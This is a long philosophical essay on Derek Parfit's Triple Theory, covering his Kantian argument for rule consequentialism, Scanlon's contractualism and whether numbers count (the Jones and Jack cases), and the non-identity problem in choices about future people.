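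Parfit can give this reply because he is assessing principles rather than acts. Earlier in the Tanner Lectures, he had discussed a Kantian principle on which we may treat people only in ways to which they could rationally consent. He saw that it might require a mother to save a stranger's life instead of her own child's leg, because the stranger could not rationally consent to die for the sake of a leg. Many of us would find that hard to believe, and he considered weakening the principle. By asking which principles everyone should accept, he could consider what the world would be like without strong parental love.

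The difficulty remains when the rescuers are strangers to everyone on the rocks, because the optimific principle then tells them to save the five, and the mother loses her daughter. Parfit must say of her, as he did of Blue, that she could rationally choose this principle because of the many lives it would save elsewhere. Someone may object that saving strangers, however many, could not give a mother sufficient reason to choose her child's death. This view is harder to dismiss than egoism because it isn't selfish. But it implies that even saving a million other people's children would not give her sufficient reason, and in that case Parfit's claim seems to me more plausible.

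### Setting aside beliefs about wrongness

White might instead object that she could not rationally choose a certain principle because it permits wrong acts. Parfit's Deontic Beliefs Restriction excludes this objection, because it requires us to set aside our beliefs about which acts are wrong while applying the formula. Without the restriction, we would be claiming that certain acts are wrong because nobody could choose principles that permit them, and that nobody could choose such principles because the acts are wrong. Parfit called this defense of the restriction the Circularity Argument and thought it decisive. He added that Kant follows the same restriction, since Kant never appeals to the wrongness of lying promises to show that a man could not will a world of them.

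*On What Matters* illustrates the restriction with two principles. According to the Harmful Means Principle, it is wrong to seriously injure one person as a means of benefiting others. According to the Greater Burden Principle, we may impose a burden on one person if that is the only way to save someone else from a much greater burden. Suppose you and White lie in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save White's life only by using your body as a shield, which will crush your leg. The Harmful Means Principle forbids this and the Greater Burden Principle permits it.

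At this stage, the restriction prevents you from arguing that you could not rationally choose the Greater Burden Principle because it is wrong to use people in this way. You can point out that you would lose a leg, and that people might live in fear if others could use their bodies without asking. White can point out that she would lose her life. If these are the only considerations, you could rationally choose the Greater Burden Principle, but White could hardly choose the Harmful Means Principle.

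The Greater Burden Principle might still fail if it applied in every case. Parfit argued that the optimific principles would not let doctors secretly kill a patient to save several others with her organs, because people who knew that doctors accepted such a principle would be anxious and stop trusting them. A rule consequentialist can therefore defend many familiar prohibitions, but only where accepting them has good effects.

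McNaughton and Rawling asked why a person may not appeal to the features that usually make acts wrong, such as the fact that an act breaks a promise. Parfit admitted that he should have answered this question. He replied that she may appeal to such a feature, but not to its tendency to make acts wrong. She can say that people need to cooperate and to know what others will do, and that these needs give everyone reason to choose a principle that requires keeping promises.

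The argument depends heavily on the restriction against appealing to our beliefs about wrongness. In the Tanner Lectures, Parfit wrote that once we set these beliefs aside, we should expect to reach consequentialist conclusions. He suggested that anyone who wants to avoid those conclusions should follow Sidgwick, who appealed to such beliefs, though critically. A critic who accepts the restriction must find reasons against harming people that do not depend on the wrongness of harming them.

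### Reasons against harming as a means

*The Kantian argument for consequentialism* (Otsuka, 2009) disputes Parfit's claim that the choosers would lack decisive reasons to pick principles that prohibit harming. One way to support this objection depends on what makes an outcome best. Outcomes include people's acts, so everyone may have impartial reason to want a world in which nobody kills one person as a means of saving others. If so, principles that forbid such killing might be optimific partly because of what they forbid. Parfit's argument would then succeed, but opponents of consequentialism could accept its conclusion without giving up their prohibitions.

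Parfit's definition blocks part of this move, because it ranks outcomes by the reasons that their own features give us, and he treated reasons that come from people's rights as a separate kind. Most opponents of consequentialism also want a prohibition that forbids each person to kill, even to prevent more killings by others. This prohibition does not follow even if killings make an outcome worse. If one killing would prevent five others, someone who wants as few killings as possible has reason to hope that it happens.

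Hooker raises a related doubt in *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?* (2014). Parfit seems to equate impartiality with agent-neutrality, where a reason is agent-neutral if it is a reason for everyone. Hooker replies that some agent-neutral considerations are silly and others are not impartial. For example, if everyone has reason to want Anna to be rich, that reason is agent-neutral, but it plainly favours Anna. He doubts that Kantian contractualism and rule consequentialism will realistically converge.

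Otsuka's conclusion could also rest on the facts that make harming wrong. Perhaps the fact that an act would use White as a means gives decisive reason to reject a principle permitting it, whether or not the act is wrong. Parfit discussed this possibility using two cases. In Tunnel, a runaway train is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it into another tunnel, where it will kill White. In Bridge, the bystander can save the five only by opening a trapdoor under White, so that she falls in front of the train and her body triggers its brake. Many people think it permissible to save the five in Tunnel but wrong in Bridge, where White's death is the means of saving them.

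White has little reason to care whether she dies as a means or as a side effect. Parfit thought that if she could rationally consent to dying as a side effect, she could also consent to dying as a means, since her death "would then at least do some good". The bystander's reasons are harder to assess. In his later replies, Parfit suggested that the fact that the bystander would be killing White as a means gives him a decisive reason not to act only by making the act wrong. If it did not make the act wrong, Bridge would be like Tunnel, and the bystander would have sufficient reason to save the five. Parfit compared this to the view that artificial birth control is wrong. Few people think its being artificial would give anyone a decisive reason to avoid it if using it were not wrong.

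To accept this reply, we have to imagine that killing someone as a means is not wrong. Parfit conceded that this may be hard if we think such killing could not fail to be wrong. Elsewhere he accepted that how others treat a person can matter to her apart from any judgment about wrongness. For example, he thought that people could seldom rationally agree in advance to sexual acts that they would not consent to at the time, because the absence of consent changes the nature of the act. An opponent can say something similar about having one's body used as a brake. In Bridge, though, White dies either way, and it is doubtful that a dislike of being used could outweigh the lives of five other people.

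Kieran Setiya's objection also starts from the facts that make an act wrong. If these facts always give us decisive reasons not to do the act, then someone who knows them and their force already knows what to do. In *Wrong-making Reasons*, Setiya concludes that the Kantian formula has little practical use. Parfit replied that some facts give us decisive reasons only by making an act wrong, so we may need to know whether it is wrong before we can know what to do. The formula can help when we are undecided, or when we want to check whether our beliefs are justified. If Setiya is right, this gives Otsuka some support, since the features that make harming wrong would give us decisive reasons without any appeal to wrongness. We would still need to show that a reason not to do such acts is also a reason to choose principles that forbid them.

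Parfit thought that an act's wrongness could be a further reason not to do it. McNaughton and Rawling object that he counts the same reasons twice, once when people choose the principles and again when someone deciding how to act treats the resulting wrongness as a reason. Parfit answered that one fact can have two implications. The suffering an act would cause is a reason not to do it. That suffering may also make the act blameworthy and impossible to justify to others, and most of us have some further reason to avoid acts of that kind.

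### When accepting a principle does harm

Gideon Rosen objects to the formula itself in *Might kantian contractualism be the supreme principle of morality?*, using what he calls "annoying counterexamples". These depend on the difference between accepting a principle and doing what it requires. Suppose that an evil gremlin will destroy the world if everyone accepts a principle against torture. Nobody could then rationally will that everyone accept it, so the formula no longer condemns torture on that ground. Yet the gremlin's threat has nothing to do with what is wrong with torturing people. Rosen argues that modifying the formula to handle such cases would make it too complex and ad hoc to be the supreme principle of morality.

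To address the rule consequentialist version of the problem, Nebel (2012) suggests in a guest blog post that we judge principles by what would happen if everyone followed them. Following a principle here means succeeding in doing what it requires. People can refrain from torture without accepting any principle about it, so they need not provoke the gremlin. The objection could then succeed only if nothing anyone did would stop the gremlin, and in that case it would not matter what anyone did. Nebel also thinks the change makes principles easier to evaluate, because we can ignore the effects of mistakes, self-deception and weakness of will.

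That last advantage has a drawback. If we consider only what would happen if everyone succeeded in following a rule, we ignore the burdens of teaching it and people's failures to obey it. Rule consequentialism was appealing partly because it took these into account. A defender of Parfit could keep the appeal to acceptance and exclude effects unrelated to how people would act, but that would be the kind of ad hoc clause that Rosen complains about.

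Parfit could not rely much on the fact that gremlins do not exist, because he thought that some moral truths hold in every possible world. In his 2017 replies he wrote that he did not see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong. If it is wrong even in the gremlin's world, a formula that does not imply that it is wrong there is not true without exception. Parfit could still defend his more modest claim that we have strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory unless it conflicts too often with our intuitions. A few cases involving gremlins would not show that it does.

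## Whether the numbers count in Scanlon's contractualism

Parfit's argument from Kant relies heavily on counting, since White must weigh millions of other lives against her own. Scanlon's contractualism originally allowed little such counting. Parfit thought this was a mistake, and that people should be able to object to a principle partly because of how many of them it would burden.

### Justifying a principle to each person

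Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?* quotes a fuller wording of Scanlon's Formula, which tests acts against principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". The agreement is hypothetical. We ask what each person could say against a principle if she wanted to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Someone who wanted only to protect her own interests could reject any principle that burdened her.

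The formula expresses an ideal of justifiability to each person. If I leave you with a heavy burden, I should be able to justify this to you in particular, and it may not be enough to tell you that other people gained more in total. Scanlon drew from this ideal what Parfit called the Individualist Restriction, on which a person may reject a principle only because of what it implies for herself or for some other individual. A companion rule, the Impersonalist Restriction, excludes appeals to the impersonal badness of outcomes. Parfit explains that the strength of a person's objection depends on the size of her burden and on other factors, such as how badly off she is and whether she is responsible for the situation. In the simplest version, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest any one person has to the alternative. We can ignore much weaker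 objections, however many people have them.

Scanlon's best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* concerns Jones, who is in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Suppose that his hour of pain is as bad as the interruption would be for a million viewers taken together. If five million people are watching, a utilitarian must leave Jones in pain until the match ends. Under the Individualist Restriction, even a hundred million viewers would make no difference, because none of them would lose more than fifteen minutes of football.

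### Ties and near-ties

The simplest version has the awkward implication that the numbers don't count when the burdens are equal. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others from drowning, no one has a stronger personal objection than anyone else, because each of the six will die if left behind. The philosopher John Taurek reasoned similarly and concluded that he would toss a coin, giving each person an equal chance.

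Scanlon wanted to avoid this conclusion and suggested that numbers can break ties. Suppose that Adam is on one rock and that Beth and Carl are on another. If only Adam and Beth were in danger, their claims would balance. Carl can complain about a principle that lets the rescuer save Adam, because it lets her decide as if Carl were not there. His complaint is about how the principle treats him, so the restriction allows it.

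Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, doubts this is enough. A lottery that gave Beth and Carl a two-in-three chance of being saved would also let Carl's presence make a difference, but Adam might still win. Carl's complaint also becomes no stronger if a billion people are on the rock with him, although most of us think the case for saving the larger group grows with its size.

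Scanlon's second qualification is that numbers also count when one burden is not much smaller than another. Otherwise we would have to save one person from death rather than any number from permanent paralysis. He called a lesser harm "relevant" to a greater one if it is serious enough to be weighed against it. Paralysis is plausibly relevant to death and a headache is not, so enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death, while no number of headaches could. Zhang objects that Scanlon does not explain what makes a harm relevant, or why someone who accepts the Individualist Restriction may add up relevant harms.

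A further problem arises when three groups need help. Suppose that losing a thumb is relevant to paralysis but not to death. Enough cases of paralysis outweigh one death, and enough lost thumbs outweigh those cases of paralysis, yet one death outweighs any number of lost thumbs. If we can help only one group, another group's claim will outweigh the claim of whichever group we choose. Scanlon himself, in a 2002 remark that Zhang quotes, called this the part of his book that "seemed to me least satisfactory".

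### Jack and the other patients

Parfit had been arguing against the restriction since *Justifiability to each person* (2003). He returned to it in his Bern paper, choosing cases in which the benefit to one person is much larger than the benefit to each of the others, to avoid complications about ties. He agreed with Scanlon that the utilitarian conclusion about people like Jones is unacceptable, but he thought utilitarians were right to count the numbers. Their mistake, in his view, was to believe that it makes no moral difference how benefits and burdens are distributed between people.

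In his two cases, Jack and several other patients, all aged twenty-five, have conditions that will shorten their lives. Their doctors must choose whom to treat.

| | Jack lives to | Each of the others lives to |
|---|---|---|
| **Case One:** no treatment | 30 | 70 |
| Treat Jack | 70 | 70 |
| Treat the others | 30 | 75 |
| **Case Two:** no treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Treat Jack alone | 70 | 30 |
| Treat everyone | 35 | 35 |

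In Case One, we can give Jack forty more years of life or give each of the others five. The Individualist Restriction implies that we should treat Jack however many others there are. Parfit thought this too extreme if the number was very large, but he found it fairly plausible that we should treat Jack rather than eight, twelve, twenty or even more of the others. Eight others would together gain forty years, the same as Jack, but twenty would gain a hundred, so treating Jack rather than twenty others would not maximize years of life.

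In Case One, there are two possible reasons to favour Jack. He would gain eight times as much as anyone else could, and without treatment he would be much worse off than the others, since he would die at thirty and they would live to seventy. Scanlon's restriction relies on the first reason, but we cannot tell from this case which of the two matters.

Case Two removes the second by giving everyone the same baseline. Without treatment, all the patients die at thirty. If the doctors treat everyone, Jack lives to thirty-five instead of seventy, so he can complain of losing thirty-five years. If they treat Jack alone, each of the others can complain of losing only five. The restriction therefore requires the doctors to treat Jack alone, even if they could instead give five more years each to Jack and a million other people. Parfit called this "clearly false". Treating everyone would give the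 patients over five million more years of life in total and share those years much more fairly.

With seven others, the two treatments produce the same total, since either Jack would gain forty years or all eight people would gain five years each. Someone who cared only about the total would be indifferent. Parfit thought the doctors ought to treat everyone, because the forty years would then be more fairly distributed. He believed that the outcome of treating everyone would be better even with six others, or perhaps fewer. Jack and six others would gain only thirty-five years between them, so Parfit was prepared to accept a smaller total in exchange for a fairer distribution.

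The main difference between the cases is how long the others would live without help. A smaller difference is that when the doctors do not favour Jack, he gets five years in Case Two but nothing in Case One. This hardly affects the argument, because even if the second treatment in Case Two helped a million others and left Jack to die at thirty, it would still be very hard to defend giving him the forty years.

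A defender of Scanlon could appeal to the qualification about burdens that are not much smaller. Five years of life may be serious enough to weigh against forty, and if so, numbers would count in Case Two. But the possible gains are the same in Case One, so this reply cannot explain why twenty others should lose to Jack there when seven are enough in Case Two. To explain that, we have to consider how badly off people are to begin with.

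Parfit acknowledged that such cases are uncommon. Often we could give everyone an equal benefit, and then nobody could reasonably reject a principle requiring this. He used the unusual cases because they isolate what the restriction adds to Scanlon's view.

### Stronger claims for the worse off

Parfit's alternative is the Contractualist Priority View, on which people have stronger moral claims, and stronger grounds to reject a principle, the worse off they are. Scanlon had already accepted something like it. He thought that if we can either partly relieve a woman's severe pain or do more for someone in mild pain, the woman's worse situation strengthens her claim to the smaller benefit. Parfit wanted him to give this idea more weight.

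Parfit gave no weights, but as a rough illustration, suppose that in Case One a year of life counts, on average, three times as much for Jack as for someone who will reach seventy anyway. Jack's forty years then count as a hundred and twenty, and the others have the stronger claim only if there are more than twenty-four of them. In Case Two, the others would otherwise die at thirty, while most of Jack's extra years would come after he had already outlived everyone else. Those later years count for less, so it makes sense that six others might be enough.

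Scanlon had thought that the Individualist Restriction made his theory a clear alternative to utilitarianism. These cases suggest that the theory does not need it. A contractualist who counts numbers and gives priority to the worse off will still often disagree with a utilitarian, as Parfit's verdict about twenty patients in Case One shows.

The Priority View is less successful with Jones. Enough viewers would outweigh any finite extra weight we give to his pain. It is also unclear whether he is worse off than they are in the relevant way. He is much worse off during the match, but he may have been better off than most of them over his whole life. Parfit wrote that the others in Case Two could appeal to their greater total gain "in significant amounts of five years per person". This may imply a further condition that fifteen minutes of football would not meet. If so, Parfit also needs to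 explain which benefits are large enough to count, and the Priority View does not do this.

### What Scanlon changed

*Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (Stepanians and Frauchiger 2021) contains both Parfit's paper and Scanlon's reconsideration of the issue, *Contractualism and Justification* (2021). Scanlon explains that he had two motives for excluding sums. He wanted to avoid the wrong answer about Jones, and he wanted to describe one particular kind of wrong, which he identified by the remorse it makes appropriate. When he read Peter Singer's argument that we should give money for famine relief, he was troubled most by his failure to respond to starving people's reasons for wanting his help, which was different from regretting that something bad was happening. He inferred that only personal reasons can be grounds for rejecting a principle, and then that we should compare these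 reasons one person at a time.

Scanlon now thinks the second inference was too quick. Even if the number of people affected is never someone's ground for rejecting a principle, it may help determine whether her rejection is reasonable. Suppose we can rescue either five people or twenty. Someone among the five has a very strong reason to want us to save the five, but it would be unreasonable for her to insist on this when so many others have equally strong reasons to want us to save the twenty. Someone among the twenty can therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits us to save the five instead. Her objection is still her own, because its ground is that she will die.

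Scanlon can accept this and still hold that Jones should be freed. He had excluded numbers because he assumed that, if they mattered, reasons would add up like weights, so that enough football fans could outweigh anything. He gave up this assumption along with the idea that reasons have a basic strength that we can measure before comparing them. On his revised view, we have to judge whether a reason is sufficient for rejecting a principle, given all the reasons on the other side. Twenty people's lives can make one person's reason insufficient, but Jones can still reasonably insist on being freed when a hundred million people are enjoying a match.

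Scanlon has another reason to be wary of simply comparing burdens. Parfit had pointed out that if you could never reasonably refuse a burden when someone else would otherwise bear a much greater one, you might have to give up a vital organ to a stranger who would gain more years from it than you would lose. Scanlon answers that people can object to a principle because of what it would be like to live under it. If they had to weigh everyone else's interests against their own before every decision, it would paralyse them. A principle that requires someone to ruin her clothes to save a drowning child is much easier to live with, partly because such emergencies are rare.

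Scanlon admits that his revised view explains less than the original. On the original view, we could try to compare two people's burdens by asking which would be worse if both fell within a single life. A woman can sensibly ask whether she would rather lose a leg or five years of life, but nothing in her own life corresponds to the difference between five other people dying and twenty. When Scanlon says that the deaths matter to the reasonableness of an objection and the missed football does not, he is making something close to a moral judgment, and the theory was supposed to explain such judgments.

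The philosopher Johann Frick offers a harder case. We can rescue a trapped miner, or spend the same money on safety equipment that will cut each working miner's risk of being trapped from three per cent to one. With a thousand miners, we should expect the equipment to prevent about twenty from being trapped. Yet each working miner's personal reason to want it is that it lowers his own risk by two percentage points, while the trapped miner will die without our help. Frick concludes that, if it would be wrong to let the twenty die later, we may have to appeal to the impersonal value of their lives. Scanlon suggests that the number of future deaths might instead make it unreasonable for the trapped miner to insist on being saved, but he is unsure about this and about what we ought to do.

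### Human life as a further value

Frick's conclusion is one form of moral pluralism. Another pluralist might say that saving the smaller group wrongs no one but is still wrong because it shows too little regard for human life. Scanlon cites Elizabeth Anscombe and Véronique Munoz-Dardé as having discussed this possibility.

The suggestion depends on how we separate personal from impersonal reasons. Personal reasons include more than a person's own well-being. Someone can object that a principle arbitrarily favours others even if it does not harm her, since the objection concerns her standing among the people to whom we owe a justification. Our reason not to fill the Grand Canyon with rubbish is partly impersonal, since it comes partly from the canyon itself. If nobody on the more crowded rock has a stronger personal reason than the people on the other, perhaps the survival of more people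 matters in something like the way the canyon does. This value could settle what we should do only when the claims on each side are evenly balanced, so it need not override anyone's claim.

That limit makes the suggestion attractive to someone who wants to keep the Individualist Restriction, but useless in Case Two, where Jack could lose thirty-five years, much more than anyone else could. Scanlon raises a different difficulty. If a rescuer could easily save everyone on a rock and takes only some of them, each person she leaves behind can reasonably object. It would be odd if saving five people on one rock instead of twenty on another were wrong for a completely different reason. Zhang thinks pluralists concede too much, because helping people in danger is a central part of what we owe to one another. A theory of what we owe to one another should imply which group to save.

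### Individual reasons to want a rule that counts

Zhang proposes to keep the Individualist Restriction by distinguishing what justifies a rule for settling conflicts between people's interests from what the rule tells us to consider. An individualist must justify the rule by appealing only to the reasons of single people, but those people may each have good personal reasons to want a rule that takes account of numbers.

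Zhang uses the case of a stamp collector to explain why the rule should ignore headaches when a life is at stake. The collector wants a rare stamp, which he could afford if he hid his uncle's asthma medicine so that his uncle died and left him money. Normally, the fact that something would improve his collection gives him a reason to do it. Here it gives him no reason, because the value of his uncle's life "disables" that reason by making it inappropriate to weigh a stamp against the life. In the same way, the prospect of curing a headache gives us no reason to let someone die. The prospect of preventing paralysis still gives us a reason, so people facing paralysis are entitled to have their interests taken into account.

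One might reply that the collector does have a reason, but one so weak that we fail to notice it. Zhang answers that even very weak reasons can properly affect a choice between lives. If the uncle and another relative both fell ill and there was medicine for only one, we could appropriately consider a slight difference in their chances of survival, but considering the stamp would be objectionable. This seems right, and it gives Scanlon's idea of relevance some of the explanation it lacked. The account less clearly covers Jones, who is in agony but in no danger of dying. We would have to say that another person's severe pain can also disable our reasons to provide entertainment.

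Zhang's positive argument for counting appeals to equal consideration. Each person has reason to want us to give her interests the same consideration as everyone else's, and on Zhang's interpretation this supports saving the larger group. But Taurek also appealed to equal concern, and thought that a coin toss expressed it better. Zhang therefore needs to show that someone on the more crowded rock would not receive equal consideration if her rescuer tossed a coin.

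### What we could say to Jack

Parfit's revision departs further from Scanlon's original idea than Scanlon's own revision or Zhang's. Parfit writes that the doctors have to treat everyone in Case Two only if each of the others can appeal to the greater total benefit, "speaking on behalf of this group". A patient who speaks this way complains about the loss of many years, not just her own five, and no one person would suffer that loss. The Individualist Restriction was meant to exclude such complaints.

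Even so, the doctors could justify the decision to Jack. They could tell him that without treatment everyone would die as young as he would, and that he has no better claim than the others to reach seventy while they die at thirty. This takes his situation and his loss into account. It would be much harder to justify the opposite decision to the others, who would die at thirty because each of them could have gained less than Jack. Scanlon could say much the same under his revised view. Each patient would object to her own early death, and the number of patients would make it unreasonable for Jack to insist on forty more years. This answer stays closer to the idea of individual objections, though it leaves more to judgment.

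Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, argues that once people can combine their objections, contractualism no longer needs to treat persons as separate. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit claimed that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological facts, and that in some imaginary cases there is no answer to whether a future person would be you. If surgeons transplanted each half of your brain into a different body, it would be an empty question which of the resulting people was you. Scanlon's original theory needs answers to such questions, because it lets a person add up burdens across her own life but not across different people's lives. Suikkanen suggests that under Parfit's version the objections could instead come from momentary stages of people's lives, which could combine their objections whether or not they belonged to the same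 person.

This would make Parfit's later ethics consistent with his earlier view of persons, but it fits poorly with his explanation of Case One. Jack has the stronger claim there because his whole life would be much shorter than the others'. At twenty-eight he may be as happy as they are, and having few stages after it does not make a momentary stage of his life worse off. Unless the theory also covers how these stages are connected, it will be hard to explain why Jack should have the treatment.

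## Policies that are worse for no one

Jack and the other patients will exist whatever their doctors decide, so we can compare how each would fare under either treatment. Many choices that affect the future also determine who will exist, which rules out this comparison. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) introduces this difficulty with three imagined women.

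### Three mothers

Ruth is pregnant. Her child has a disease that will kill the child at forty. If Ruth takes a painless treatment, the child will live to eighty instead.

Sarah is deciding whether to have a child. Any child she conceives will have the same disease and die at forty. The disease has no earlier effects, so the child's life would probably be well worth living. Sarah and her husband strongly want a child and cannot adopt.

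Clare also wants a child. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and live to forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without the disease, who will live to eighty.

Ruth would clearly act wrongly if she refused the treatment, because her child would lose forty years of life. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait, but it is harder to explain why Clare ought to. If she conceives now, her child cannot complain of losing forty years, because if she had waited, this child would never have existed and a different child would have lived to eighty. Clare's choice raises the Non-Identity Problem within a single family.

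People can miss the problem because the phrase "her child" is ambiguous. If it means whichever child Clare turns out to have, then conceiving now would be worse for her child. In the same sense, the mayor may be taller next year because a different person holds the office.

Clare's case conflicts with two principles that many people find natural. According to the Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. According to the Narrow Deontic Principle, an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Together they imply that things would go no worse if Clare conceived at once, and that she would do nothing wrong.

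### From one child to several centuries

The problem extends well beyond decisions about when to have children. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) claimed that a person would never have existed if his parents had not conceived him within a month of when they did. He called this the Time-Dependence Claim. A major public policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. These effects spread through the population without fading, so two different policies will eventually lead to entirely different sets of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit asking how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if railways and cars had never existed.

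Suppose a large community must choose between two energy policies. The cheaper one would increase global warming and greatly lower the quality of life for several later centuries. It would also kill many people through floods, droughts, heat waves and hurricanes. But if the community had chosen the more expensive policy, none of the people affected would have existed. If their lives are worth living, the cheaper policy is not worse for any of them, even those it kills. The narrow principles therefore imply that the cheaper policy would not make things go worse and could not be wrong. Parfit thought this conclusion was clearly false and gave us a decisive reason to reject both principles.

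He also held the No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect on future lives is worse for the particular people who live them. On this view, the community has just as strong a reason to avoid the cheaper policy as it would if the same people were going to exist either way. Parfit at first assumed that most people would agree, but by 2017 he accepted that they did not. Some still held the narrow principles, and many others held a Two-Tier View, on which such effects still matter, but matter less, when they are worse for no one. Otsuka, in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, sides with Scanlon against Parfit, arguing that it matters whether a person is worse off than she could have been.

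The No Difference View is harder to accept in the case of the mothers than in the case of the energy policy. It implies that, other things being equal, Clare has as strong a reason to wait as Ruth has to take the treatment, although only Ruth's child could say, "You could have let me live to eighty." Parfit pointed out that the problem is important either way. If the view is false, the bad effects of many policies matter less than we thought. If it is true, many moral theories are mistaken, because they imply or assume that it cannot be true.

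### Rights and harms

One might try to explain what Clare does wrong by how she treats her child, since an act can wrong someone without making her worse off overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example discussed by James Woodward, in which an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. Seana Shiffrin similarly claims that if a gold bar falls from the sky onto your head as a gift, the blow harms you, even though the gold more than makes up for it.

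Parfit objected that explanations based on the child's rights or on harm to the child cannot distinguish Clare from Sarah. Both women knowingly conceive a child who will probably have a good life and die at forty. If Clare's act violated her child's rights, or harmed the child in a way that made the act wrong, Sarah's act would do the same. But Sarah's act is not wrong. Clare's act is wrong because she could easily have conceived a different child who would have lived to eighty. We cannot explain this by considering only actual people, since that other child never exists.

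Clare may love her child just as much as Sarah loves hers. Someone might object that Clare shows a lack of concern that Sarah does not, but Clare had no chance to give this child a longer life, so she did not neglect one.

Appeals to rights are more plausible when the parents also mistreat the child. In a case devised by Gregory Kavka, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract this child would almost certainly never have existed. The couple seem to violate the child's right not to be a slave. Critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this objection would also condemn an enslaved couple who have a child knowing that it will be born into slavery. This resembles Parfit's comparison of Clare and Sarah, but here the parents also differ in that only the first couple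 exploit their child for money.

The energy policy kills people, so it might also violate their rights. Parfit had suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that people who owe their lives to a choice, and so do not regret it, might waive such rights. Even if they would not, a right not to be killed does not cover people whose lives are merely much less good than other people's lives would have been. The policy would still seem wrong if it killed nobody.

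### Boonin's solution

In a 2014 book on the problem, the philosopher David Boonin also rejects several of these explanations. He agrees with Parfit that choices like Clare's can make things go much worse, but denies that they are wrong. He therefore gives up the narrow principle about outcomes but keeps the one about acts.

Boonin's counterpart to Clare is Wilma. As Katz tells the story in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Wilma could avoid a high risk of having a blind child by taking an inexpensive pill every day for two months before conceiving. She finds this inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter, Pebbles, is incurably blind but happy to be alive. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a sighted son called Rocks.

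Boonin admits it is implausible to deny that Wilma acts wrongly. He also considers a wealthy society that chooses a risky energy policy to raise its standard of living slightly. Five hundred years later, toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people, none of whom would have existed under a safer policy. Boonin calls the claim that this choice is not wrong the "Even More Implausible Conclusion". He accepts it because he thinks every other solution has worse implications.

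Boonin also tries to make these conclusions easier to believe. Most of us think that a rich person who could save a distant child's life with a fairly small donation does nothing wrong by keeping the money, though it would be better to give it. Perhaps Wilma's choice is similar. Boonin wrote to Parfit that this was not his main example, but Parfit died before he could revise his discussion of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boonin also suggests that we condemn such choices because we confuse them with ordinary ones, in which a low quality of life usually means that someone has made a person worse off. But many philosophers who understand the distinction still think these choices are wrong.

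Parfit replied to the comparison with charity by considering cases in which the better act would not burden the agent. He proposed that an act is wrong if it makes the outcome much worse and the agent has an alternative that is worse for no one, respects everyone's rights and is not morally flawed in any other way. If Wilma could have the healthy child with no trouble at all, she could not excuse herself, as the rich person might, by saying that the better act would have been a burden. Boonin could answer that in real life there is nearly always some burden. Parfit thought that this was beside the point, because how much morality can demand of us is a separate question. Boonin claims that such acts cannot be wrong if they are worse for no one, so a single counterexample would refute his claim.

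Boonin can still reject Parfit's principle, and Parfit's only further argument is that his principle is more plausible than Boonin's. But Boonin would then have to say that Wilma may bring about a much worse outcome even when she gains nothing by it. This is considerably harder to believe than the claim that she may spare herself two months of taking pills.

### Why nobody seems able to object

Scanlon wanted his theory to cover what we owe to future people, and thought it would be "obviously too narrow" if it covered only human beings who exist now. In the Bern paper, Parfit tests this with another version of the energy case. The policy he calls selfish would be somewhat better for the people choosing it, but would greatly lower the quality of life more than a century later. Under Scanlon's Formula, the policy is wrong only if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably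 reject. The Impersonalist Restriction excludes appeals to the badness of outcomes, so that person must have a personal reason for rejecting the principle.

The people who will live under the selfish policy have no burden to cite, though they seem to have the strongest complaint, because their lives are worth living and they owe their existence to the policy. The people who would have lived under the better policy would have had much better lives. But if the community chooses the selfish policy, they will never exist, and Parfit thought that we cannot appeal to objections from people who never exist. Pummer similarly says in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that failing to create happy people gives rise to no "ghostly" complaints.

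That leaves people who are alive now, and they gain from the selfish policy. They have a personal reason to reject a principle forbidding it, because they would bear the burden of giving it up. Nobody has a personal reason to reject a principle permitting it, so this small burden seems to be enough reason to reject the principle forbidding it.

A principle against selfish energy policies could well be optimific, and people could rationally will it for impartial reasons. But if people alive now could reasonably reject this principle, it would fail the Triple Theory's test from Scanlon, and such policies would not count as wrong under the theory.

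One could accept this result by adopting what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, according to which an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it has wronged. On this view, we could still wrong people without making them worse off, as we may do when we wrong the dead. Parfit conceded that the claim has psychological and moral force. But he pointed out that we could avoid giving anyone grounds for complaint by doing nothing at all, and he thought that morality also involves doing good.

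### Objecting that things would go much worse

Scanlon does not deny that outcomes can be impersonally bad. He thinks, for example, that an animal's pain gives us reason to relieve it, and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault. He adopted the restriction because his formula describes only one part of morality, what we owe to each other. Impersonal reasons are by definition not forms of concern that we owe to other individuals.

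Parfit replied that a definition can settle this only if "wrong" has its special contractualist meaning. He thought Scanlon's Formula should also cover acts that are wrong in other senses, such as being blameworthy, and a definition cannot show that the badness of an outcome is irrelevant to whether an act is blameworthy. Scanlon could keep the restriction and add that acts his formula condemns may sometimes be justified because they prevent things from going much worse. But this would only justify some acts. It would give him no grounds for condemning the selfish policy, which his formula seems to permit.

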